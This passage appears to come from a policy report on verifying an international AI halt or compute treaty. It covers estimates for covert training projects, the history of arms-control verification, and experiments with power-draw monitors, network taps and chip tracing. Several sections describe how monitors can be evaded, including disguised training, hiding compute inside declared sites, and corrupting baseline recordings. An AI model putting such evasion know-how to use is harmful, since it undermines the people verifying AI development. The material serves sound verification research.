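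Outsiders would also find it harder over time to judge what a hidden project could do. Some people have suggested that, during a halt, international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a covert project might have, to learn how far a covert project could get. The MIRI researcher is undecided about this idea, because it could be a sensible test of the treaty's defenses or a way for the authorities to build the dangerous system themselves.

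Letting the legal frontier grow also makes an open breakout more dangerous. Larsen links to a critique by Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips in *AI 2040* "dry tinder" because governments could quickly switch a huge stock of legal chips to restricted research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen accepts that a version of the plan could limit compute instead of algorithms, and says this version would be easier to enforce. However, each hidden chip would matter more if the legal industry were smaller, so limiting compute could increase the danger of a secret breakout while reducing the danger of an open one.

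### How much the estimates move

The table below combines the slowdown formula with the detection model. It again compares a covert project with a company that has 20 million chips, and gives the chance that the project completes one year of that company's work before anyone detects it. The yearly chances of detection at the top of the last three columns are invented. The hidden stocks cover the range in *AI 2040*.

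| Hidden chips | Time needed | 55% a year | 30% a year | 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 36 years | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| 500,000 | 18 years | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 16% |
| 2.8 million | 4.6 years | 2% | 19% | 61% |

The AI Futures Project's figure of less than 10 percent is consistent with most of the table, but a well-hidden project with 2.8 million chips would have a much better chance of finishing unnoticed. Its chance would be higher still if compute mattered less than Larsen thinks. At the low end of Larsen's range, the largest project would need 2.9 years instead of 4.6, and at a 30 percent yearly chance of detection it would finish unnoticed 35 percent of the time. If it also started halfway to the goal, it would need about 18 months and succeed 59 percent of the time. One of the scenario's authors similarly calls covert projects "much more worrying"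 if an agreement begins after AI has started to speed up its own development.

Measurements support only some of these inputs. Chip speeds come from manufacturers, and the size of the current world stock comes from sales records, with the errors described earlier. The number of chips in 2029 is a forecast. The hidden share is a judgment, for which smuggling cases provide only partial evidence. Larsen says most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now, which researchers could study without secret information. The yearly chance of detection has the weakest public basis.

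The table also assumes that a covert project develops its own model, but it might steal a finished one. In *AI 2040*, governments quickly become confident that they can prevent such theft, and they resume building larger models in January 2030. Larsen says the exact date isn't essential, since governments could extend the pause until they were confident, but the plan does need them to agree eventually on whether theft is possible. A project that stole a model close to superintelligence could skip most of the years in the second column, and even a 55 percent yearly chance of detection might then be too low.

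## How arms control treaties have used intelligence

The chance of detecting a covert AI project depends partly on what governments have agreed to let each other see. Since 1972, several treaties have made certain kinds of spying lawful and barred the observed country from obstructing them. An AI agreement could copy these rules, although they were written for missiles and radars, which are easier to recognize from above than a training run.

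### The dispute over inspections in 1963

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, under water and, with more difficulty, in space. Seismometers could detect underground explosions, but they couldn't always tell a small one from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded such inspectors as spies.

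The main disagreement was over how many visits to allow each year. Washington first asked for 12 to 20. President Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev, in a letter published by the American Presidency Project, that the American negotiator had since mentioned only a number between eight and ten, and that Kennedy had hoped the Soviets would make a similar concession on their offer of two or three. Khrushchev believed the Americans had already hinted that they would accept his figure. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, from April 1963, instructed the American ambassador to deny this if it came up. By then Washington was asking for seven. A press report from the same month, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a new Western offer, believed to be 30 visits over seven years. Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw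 his own offer.

An invented example shows how much the number of visits mattered. Suppose 70 tremors a year might be explosions, and six of them are secret tests. Inspectors who choose tremors at random would have a 24 percent chance of visiting at least one test site with three visits and a 48 percent chance with seven. If better seismometers cut the list of ambiguous tremors to 20, still including all six tests, three visits would give them a 68 percent chance. Visits to suspected data centers would work the same way, so a treaty that allowed only a few would depend heavily on how far satellites and chip accounting could shorten the list of suspected sites.

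The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It needed no inspectors, because each country could check the others with its own instruments. It greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons, since the United States and the Soviet Union went on to conduct more than 1,000 tests underground. An AI agreement that covered only what satellites can detect might likewise push developers toward small sites and better algorithms.

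### How watching from orbit became lawful

In 1963, no treaty gave a country the right to photograph another from space. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and in 1962 it asked the United Nations to outlaw spy satellites. It dropped the demand once it had useful satellites of its own.

In May 1972 the two countries made this tolerance official in a pair of agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers. SIPRI's *Verification* traces the phrase "national technical means" to the ABM Treaty. Both agreements contain the same three rules:

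- Each side may use its national technical means to check compliance, in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law.
- Neither side may interfere with the other's means of checking.
- Neither side may deliberately conceal things in a way that impedes checking, although neither has to change its existing construction practices.

The agreements don't define national technical means. This vagueness suited both governments, and the United States did not officially admit to using photographic satellites until 1978. The clauses protect only methods consistent with international law, which include satellites, because states allow them to pass over their territory, but not spy planes in foreign airspace or recruited officials. In the secret weapons programs compared earlier, people supplied the first solid lead more often than satellites did, so the clauses don't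 protect what may be the better source.

The ban on concealment was also open to dispute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained that American crews were putting large shelters over missile silos during upgrades. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, and eventually made them smaller. Data centers are always enclosed, so a similar clause in an AI agreement would not require owners to make the interior visible from above. It could forbid unusual steps to hide a cluster, such as running it inside a working smelter, but other states would have to detect the violation before they could complain.

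SALT II, signed in 1979, extended the ban to radio signals. Missiles transmit measurements to the ground during test flights, and the treaty prohibited encrypting them when this impeded verification. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule, but was reluctant to say which measurements it needed because that would have revealed how much it could already intercept.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

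The ABM Treaty also restricted radars that give early warning of a missile attack, because a country could use them to help guide a nationwide missile defense. Any new one had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. In July 1983 American analysts found a huge unfinished radar in satellite images of the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia. It was about 750 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Construction had probably begun at least two years earlier.

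The radar's position and direction were clearly visible from space, but the treaty exempted radars for tracking objects in orbit, and the Soviet Union said this was one. The United States first raised the matter privately, in a commission the two countries had set up to discuss compliance, then publicly accused the Soviet Union in January 1984. Soviet officials replied that American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the treaty. In September 1987 they allowed three members of the US Congress to visit the site. The visitors thought the radar was very unlikely to be for directing defensive missiles, the use that most worried the Reagan administration, but the visit did not settle the dispute.

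Construction stopped a month later. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, was an open violation of the treaty. The Soviet Union dismantled the radar before it became operational.

Satellites exposed the radar years before it could work. The argument that followed lasted six years and ended mainly because the Soviet leadership had changed, rather than because the evidence had improved. It lasted so long because the exemption depended on the radar's purpose, which no photograph could show. An AI agreement that limited the size of data centers but exempted those used for inference or medical research would invite the same dispute, even though everyone could see the buildings. The delay would also matter more, because an unfinished radar threatened nobody, whereas in six years a state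 could build a data center and finish many training runs in it.

### Treaties with many members

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature a month before SALT I, has no clause protecting satellites and no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet germ weapons program grew under these rules. Negotiations on an inspection system began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes the failure partly to disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology made these disputes harder to resolve, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A data center's purpose is just as ambiguous, although a large data center is nearly as visible as a missile silo.

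Later treaties combined satellites with inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

| Agreement | Parties | Protects satellites | Bans concealment | Allows inspections |
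| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Many | No | No | No |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I (1972) | Two | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Many | No | No | No |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996, not in force) | Many | Yes | No | Yes |

A database of 128 agreements at Uppsala University in Sweden allows a broader comparison (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analyzes 99 ways of checking compliance, drawn from 31 agreements. The data record who does the checking, what the check is for and how much access inspectors get. The parties check each other directly in 58 of the 61 cases from bilateral agreements, but in only 53 percent of those from multilateral agreements, where an international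 body does the rest.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the same 99 mechanisms in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, but counted 33 treaties. They report that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, are in bilateral treaties. They infer that a non-interference clause in a multilateral AI treaty would be novel.

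This is mistaken, as the table shows. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed to limit tanks, artillery and aircraft, has both kinds of clause in Article XV (the Federation of American Scientists publishes the text). The comprehensive test ban also forbids its members to blind or jam each other's satellites. The coders may have classed the European treaty as a deal between two blocs, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, or left the clauses out. An AI treaty with many members would therefore have a precedent.

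Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used the database to score agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they provide for verification. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scores highest, at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average. But Wan and colleagues think politics better explains the highest and lowest scores, because the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand access from each other.

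The scores depend on weights the team chose. They measure what a treaty provides for, which may differ from how well it works. The Antarctic Treaty gets only 17.35, yet it lets members inspect any station on the continent at any time.

### Nuclear limits without inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Russia had already suspended its participation and opposed inspections. Three months before the treaty expired, Morić and Korda (2025) proposed in *Inspections without Inspectors* that the two countries keep its limits and check compliance by satellite.

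Under their plan, each country would resume declaring its forces and help the other's satellites count them. Crews would open silo doors as a satellite passed to show whether missiles were inside. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry unique markings. A country could also expose the top of a missile so that the other side could count its warheads. Satellite images could not distinguish real warheads from decoys, but the count would still set an upper limit on the number of real ones.

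Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of certain missile garages within six hours of an American request, to allow satellite observation. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but Morić and Korda note that both countries complied with it until 1986 without on-site inspections. They concede that an agreement verified only by satellite would leave some uncertainty, but argue that it would be easier to negotiate and could be a step toward a stricter one.

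The idea would be less useful for AI. The owner of a declared data center could open the loading doors or display racks outdoors, but this would confirm only what hardware is there, and it is harder to verify what the hardware computes. A closer equivalent might be to switch off a declared site at an agreed time while an infrared satellite recorded it cooling. That could help verify a pause, but not a limit on the size of training runs. The original proposal also benefits because large-scale silo construction is "nearly impossible to conceal", as Morić and Korda put it. The same is probably true of the largest data centers but not of those below 10 megawatts.

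### How much certainty is enough

No verification system catches everything, so governments have needed a standard for what is good enough. The Carter administration defended SALT II as "adequately" verifiable. By this it meant that the United States could identify any cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond. A few hidden missiles would have made little difference when each side had more than 2,000 launchers and bombers. In the terms used for covert AI projects, the standard is

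detection lag + time needed to respond < breakout time.

Suppose a state needs 15 to 23 months, as estimated earlier, to build a data center and finish one decisive training run. If its rivals need six months to respond (an invented figure), they must discover the project within 9 to 17 months of its start. If the state uses an existing data center, the whole violation might take 100 days, and even immediate discovery would be too late. Daley similarly writes that a detection system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model.

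Each term in the inequality is open to dispute. In the test ban debates, opponents pointed out that a cheating country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how practical it was depended on assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces the country would leave. Each side made the assumptions that supported its case. Distributed training could easily play the same role in a debate about AI, because opponents could call an agreement unverifiable by citing a hypothetical version more efficient than any yet built.

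The historical record of strong verification systems is fairly encouraging. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system for each of the three main types of nuclear agreement, though some failures may never have come to light. Each of these systems followed a weaker one, which suggests that a first AI agreement would probably be worse at catching violations than later ones.

### What Daley and Panda conclude about AI

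Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size, and argues that reducing doubt about compliance would tend to increase the fear of spying, and vice versa. To check a declaration, monitors might need records of how many chips a site has and how heavily it uses them. The same records could reveal how fast the country can assemble computing power in a crisis, or when a laboratory trains its models. A government that fears this will hand over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools don't break the cycle, because they help analysts extract secrets from the data as well as detect violations.

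The first step of this argument comes from Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that the inspected country can confirm exactly what information has left the site. Daley admits nobody knows whether this would work against a state.

*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), distinguishes two kinds of verification that writers on AI often confuse. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check limits they have set on each other. In Panda's view, uncertainty about a rival encourages governments to plan for the worst case, and good verification keeps them from doing so. Panda and McKeon want technical work to begin even if an agreement looks unlikely, and they propose an exchange between experts.

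Daley also wants joint testing before negotiating positions harden, and both articles treat the main obstacles as political. They differ on the effect of monitoring. Panda stresses that it calms rivals, while Daley warns that a technically better monitor can leave less room for a deal. Satellites have mostly had the effect Panda describes. They showed far more than the number of launchers, and the superpowers accepted them anyway. But neither could easily have stopped the other's satellites, so legalizing them conceded little. A government that opened its data center logs, by contrast, would expose information its rival might otherwise never see. Daley's warning therefore seems more important for limits on training runs, while Panda's argument seems more important for limits on buildings.

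The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), the think tank that expects China to cheat, rejects the comparison with arms control altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, unsuited to counting and capping. This objection is strong against limits on what models can do but weaker against limits on chips, which states can count.

### Evidence that a government would rather not show

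A government that detects a violation has to decide whether to reveal how it knows. A sharp photograph shows how good the satellite is, an intercept reveals which channel is being monitored, and a stolen document may identify the person who copied it. The American warning to India in 1995, described earlier, probably gave away intelligence capabilities in this way.

The United States faced the same choice over a Russian cruise missile that it believed broke the INF Treaty. American officials raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but did not name the missile in public until late 2017. Russia denied the charge and demanded evidence. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained that Russia had disguised the missile's range by combining two kinds of permitted test. NATO's members jointly endorsed the accusation within days, but by then President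 Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Disclosing the evidence earlier might have won support sooner, but it could also have helped Russia hide its next violation.

The comprehensive test ban treaty lets a member request an inspection on the basis of data from its own satellites and sensors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty's verification rules, recounts that some states opposed this because it favored those with the best technology. SIPRI described similar resentment in the 1980s. The compromise allows such evidence but requires the request to include all the data behind it, and a council of members then has 96 hours to decide on the request. The disclosure requirement protects countries from invented accusations, but it would also deter a government whose best evidence was secret. A report from a human agent would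 not qualify by itself because the rule covers only technical information.

The IAEA works more informally, and Baker notes that its inspectors receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its governing board American satellite pictures of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and demanded access to both sites. North Korea refused, and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later the United States and others gave the IAEA documents about suspected weapons research in Iran, but did not let it give Iran copies of some of them. Iran called the documents forgeries, and inspectors had to ask it to respond to evidence it could not fully examine.

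Countries can also use inspections to spy on the host. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports gave later hosts a reason to suspect inspectors, and China would probably raise the case if American specialists asked to enter its data centers.

Even a government with good evidence may not want to accuse a powerful country or its allies. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore suggest that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should trigger AI inspections automatically. That would work at declared sites, but an undeclared site has no such equipment, so someone would still have to report it. An address is useful only if inspectors have the right to go there, but it is probably the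 safest tip to pass on, because it gives away less than a photograph or an intercept and lets inspectors gather evidence that they can show to everyone.

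## Experiments and designs for inspections that fill the gaps

Satellites, sales records and spies can often show that a data center exists and roughly how big it is, but they seldom show what its chips are computing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report lists three things that governments would have to check under an agreement: where the AI chips are, whether they are doing large-scale training, and what the resulting models can do. Intelligence is most useful for locating the chips. Inspectors need instruments to check the rest, because a person standing next to a server can't see what it is computing. In the autumn of 2026, researchers published several tests of instruments that might work.

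### How declarations narrow the search

If an agreement requires governments to declare every data center above a certain size, a large undeclared one is a violation regardless of what it is used for. Without an agreement, large data centers are lawful, and an analyst who finds one has to work out its purpose.

Declarations also make warnings more reliable. In the earlier example, 1,000 suspected sites included 50 covert projects, and about 30 percent of warnings were correct. Suppose owners declare 900 of the innocent sites and inspectors confirm those declarations. Among the 100 sites left, the same warning sign would produce 40 correct warnings and 5 false ones, so 89 percent would be correct.

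Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under an agreement through declarations. Intelligence agencies could then concentrate on any chips a state hid at the start, and give inspectors the address of any suspicious site.

A state might instead hide a cluster inside a declared site. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms.

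An agreement could also open up records that foreign spies would struggle to get. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers how electricity data could reveal clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. Such a cluster and its cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock. Only about 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and most of those use much less at night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had a load nearly as steady as a cluster's.

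A cluster that shares a meter with a bigger customer is harder to spot, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors make, roughly 30,000 a year. But only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to mask a cluster as large as 20,000 H100s, so inspectors could visit all of them.

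Utilities have already done something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing electricity from the Canadian utility BC Hydro at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much as a 16-chip cluster. BC Hydro compared readings along its power lines with those from customers' meters and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. BC Hydro was reading its own equipment, whereas a government hiding a cluster from other countries could alter the data it shared or generate the power off the grid, a possibility Parshall sets aside. The method is therefore better suited to helping a government police its own companies, as a treaty this strict would require.

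### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking an agreement, which they call layers. Each layer, if governments built it fully, would cover everything from declared work to hidden data centers, rather than specializing in hidden ones, so the others would serve as backup.

| Layer | How it checks declared sites | How it deals with hidden ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Chips refuse to run work that breaks the rules |
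| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Inspectors trace chips from factory to scrapyard |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare readings with declared work and re-run parts of it | Sealed servers refuse to run work that breaks the rules |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report false declarations | Staff report the site |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or the declaration | The same |
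| National intelligence | Agents, intercepts and hacking | The same |

National intelligence matters most for finding hidden data centers because it depends least on the cooperation of the suspected state. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, which have decades of experience, because letting an international body spy would expose governments to new risks. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to catch each other's violations, since each would want to. That seems reasonable for real violations, but the false case against Iraq in 2002 would give smaller countries reason to ask for inspections before believing an accusation.

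Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of intelligence "unclear". They note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, which suggests how many people might talk, though a secret project could probably manage with fewer. Other layers of verification would make the agencies' work easier. For example, a state would need engineers to disable the security features in its chips, and any of them could become a source.

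Tracing chips has the advantage that inspectors don't have to check all of them. Suppose a country registers 10 million chips and secretly moves 100,000 of them, or 1 percent, to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

Inspectors would have to verify each chip's identity, because dummy servers fooled American inspectors in the Supermicro case. The method also can't find chips that nobody registered, so intelligence agencies would have to look for those. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater would choose whichever part of the system was easiest to beat. Even excellent monitoring of declared sites would therefore achieve little if hidden ones were easy to run.

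### How MIRI's draft treaty combines the methods

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues covers both in unusual detail. It would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations and unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, and would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² operations.

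Intelligence agencies and domestic police would search for existing chips together, using sales records, mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Owners would move the chips they declared, and any found in the search, into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Equipment on the chips could later replace some inspectors. The United States and China would lead a council that ran the agreement, and each could continue to check the other independently.

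If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This fallback is the main reason the plan could work with today's technology, because it is much easier to confirm that a machine has no power than to confirm that it is running a permitted program. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They acknowledge that it would impose costs on industry, give up America's lead in AI and risk leaking sensitive information. They also acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

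That judgment is more convincing for declared chips than for hidden ones, because sites of 16 chips are hard to find. Even one H100 running for a year can do more than 10²² operations, the threshold at which monitoring would begin.

### What could be ready within a few years

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that no state could yet verify data center rules, but estimated that states could do so within a few years. They assume that distributed training will work almost as well as training in one place and that algorithms may improve quickly, so their estimate doesn't depend on every project being large and obvious.

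They think data center rules would require two things that don't exist yet: simple monitoring hardware inside each data center, and a shared data center, trusted by both sides, that could check the resulting records without revealing them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board was more optimistic, and listed the division of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify "today or in the near future".

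Serious work on these inspections had hardly begun in 2025. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for one family of monitoring devices in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Even the highest total would buy fewer than 500 H100s at $30,000 each. Interest has grown since then. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could check AI systems without full access to them.

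### Experiments with power meters

Power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle during training but not during inference. Several teams have tested whether the two can be distinguished with a meter outside the owner's control.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip as it trained or ran 17 language models, did other kinds of computing or sat idle. A program that learned from recordings of some models classified recordings of the others with 97 percent accuracy. They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. Even without examples of the disguise being tested, the program detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth.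 Adding a rule for one telltale dip in the current raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

A program that learns from examples of cheating may miss a trick that nobody has thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoids this problem by training a program only on permitted work, so that it flags everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 chip running a small, 168-million-parameter model. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence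 of how often a busy chip would cause false alarms.

The method depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the program may learn to accept training and later fail to flag it, with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings, and later run training of their own to check that the program still flagged it. Recordings also have to cover several days. When Kimpson used only a few minutes from a single day, the program flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.

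An alarm shows only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but doesn't prove a violation.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how to detect training with a single meter on a whole facility, since putting a sensor on every chip would be a lot of work. Their program follows the training cycle, which takes about a second, even when its timing drifts. They had no recordings from a real data center, so they tested the program on simulated power data. Using a meter that took only two readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. One of eight disguises was effective, but the program still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used it when it could watch for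 a day. In small experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by a factor of roughly two to four.

These three studies are about what kind of work the chips are doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips to examine how much hidden work could run alongside declared work. Power readings alone put almost no useful limit on hidden work. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under tightly controlled conditions, an owner could hide at most about 6 percent of the machines' capacity. If that figure held for 100,000 H100s, the owner could still hide about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is half of a 10²⁶ limit but fifty times MIRI's limit, so these checks suit agreements with high limits much better than strict ones.

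### What remains untested in a real data center

None of the four studies measured a working data center. A commercial site may serve hundreds of models to customers whose demands change by the hour, and Kimpson did not test how many recordings of permitted work would cover them all. The people disguising the training also had no chance to study Kimpson's program and adapt to it, as a government would. Both H200 experiments used conventional training, so they did not test reinforcement learning, which looks more like inference.

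False alarms would also increase with the number of chips. If each of 100,000 chips had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds (an invented figure), only about 30 would be active at any moment. But a routine software update might also set off thousands at once, and only a trial at a real site would show how often that happened.

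### Secrets, cost and delay

The most serious objection is that equipment able to reveal a forbidden training run might also reveal a company's models and its customers' data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing between servers. The owner would keep the records, and inspectors would receive only a short code computed from each one. Inspectors would later choose some records at random, and the owner would have to feed them into computers in a sealed room. Those computers would repeat the work and report only an agreed result, such as whether the work broke a rule. The owner couldn't substitute a false record because its code wouldn't match the one the inspectors held.

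*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a design from 2026, would instead limit what leaves the site. All traffic would pass through the inspectors' equipment, and the owner would have to show that permitted work could have produced randomly chosen outputs. If this limited unexplained data to one megabit a second, sending out a trillion-parameter model of two terabytes would take about six months. The owner could still use the model inside the building and send out short answers, so the design would make a secret model harder to exploit but would not rule one out.

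Both designs try to work without either side trusting the other's chips, which can be insecure. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the security technologies built into Intel and AMD chips. Replacing existing AI chips with more secure ones would also be very expensive. At $30,000 each, four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Cankaya would therefore add equipment to existing data centers, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent. A company that had spent $3 billion on 100,000 H100s could probably afford the resulting $30 million to $300 million. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months. Nobody has built such a system, so these targets are compatible with Harack and colleagues' estimate of several years. Installation could be quick, but only after engineers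 have developed a design and let skilled attackers try to break it.

Ambiguous alarms could cause trouble even if the equipment worked. Cankaya warns that governments will give cheaters an easy excuse if they accept every alarm as a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if they treat every malfunction as cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that the owner pause the cluster.

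### Which agreements could start without inspectors

The evidence suggests that governments could start some agreements using satellites and spies to verify them, especially if the agreements banned interference with satellites, as earlier arms control treaties did. Other agreements would have to wait until inspectors and equipment were ready. The table gives a rough judgment for six kinds of agreement.

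| Agreement | Could it start on intelligence alone? | What it would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on new data centers above 100 megawatts | Yes | A list of existing sites |
| Temporary shutdown of large declared sites | Probably | Infrared images, with visits to settle doubts |
| National limits on AI chips | Only loosely | A register and random counts on site |
| Limit of 10²⁷ operations on training runs | No | Meters or network taps, and inspectors to guard them |
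| Required safety tests for new models | No | A way to test models without exposing them |
| MIRI's halt | Only its early stages | Inspectors at every large site, power data and checks on researchers |

A ban on building new data centers is the easiest to verify because satellites can observe construction for months before the chips arrive. Satellites would still miss a well-disguised site, so governments could rely on the ban only if one such site would not give its owner a decisive lead. The ban would also leave owners of existing data centers free to train any model.

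Governments could add whistleblower programs and interviews to any of these agreements fairly quickly, since neither needs new technology. A limit on training runs would depend more on equipment, and its success would be hard to predict until engineers had tested that equipment in a working data center whose owner was trying hard to fool them.

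## Deterrence and bargaining theory on going alone or making a deal

A government deciding whether to start a secret AI project has to weigh what it could gain against the chance of getting caught. Its rivals may have to decide whether to act on a warning that could be wrong. Theorists of arms control and deterrence have analyzed such choices for decades, and since 2024 several have applied that reasoning to AI. They disagree mainly about how much a state would gain by building superintelligence first and how much time its rivals would have to stop it.

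### When secret cheating pays

Suppose a government has agreed to limit its AI projects. If it cheats and succeeds unnoticed, it gains *G* compared with complying, and if it gets caught, it loses *L*. When the chance of getting caught is *p*, cheating pays on average if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, cheating loses on average when the chance of detection is above 50 percent. If the gain is four times the loss, the chance must be above 80 percent, and if it is 99 times the loss, above 99 percent. Heavier punishment can make up for weaker detection. For example, doubling the loss in the four-to-one case lowers the required chance from 80 to 67 percent.

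False alarms push the threshold back up, because a government that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If other states would wrongly punish a compliant government with probability *f*, it loses *f* × *L* on average, and the threshold becomes (*G* + *f* × *L*) ÷ (*G* + *L*). When gain and loss are equal, a 30 percent chance of false punishment raises the threshold from 50 to 65 percent.

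Nobody knows how large *G* would be. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that advanced AI would let a state dominate a rival with nuclear weapons. The state would have to destroy all the rival's weapons at once or stop every one from reaching its target. Either plan depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. To illustrate with invented figures, a plan with 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, would succeed only 37 percent of the time. The rival could also adapt, for example by moving its missile submarines into a lake or smuggling bombs past a missile shield.

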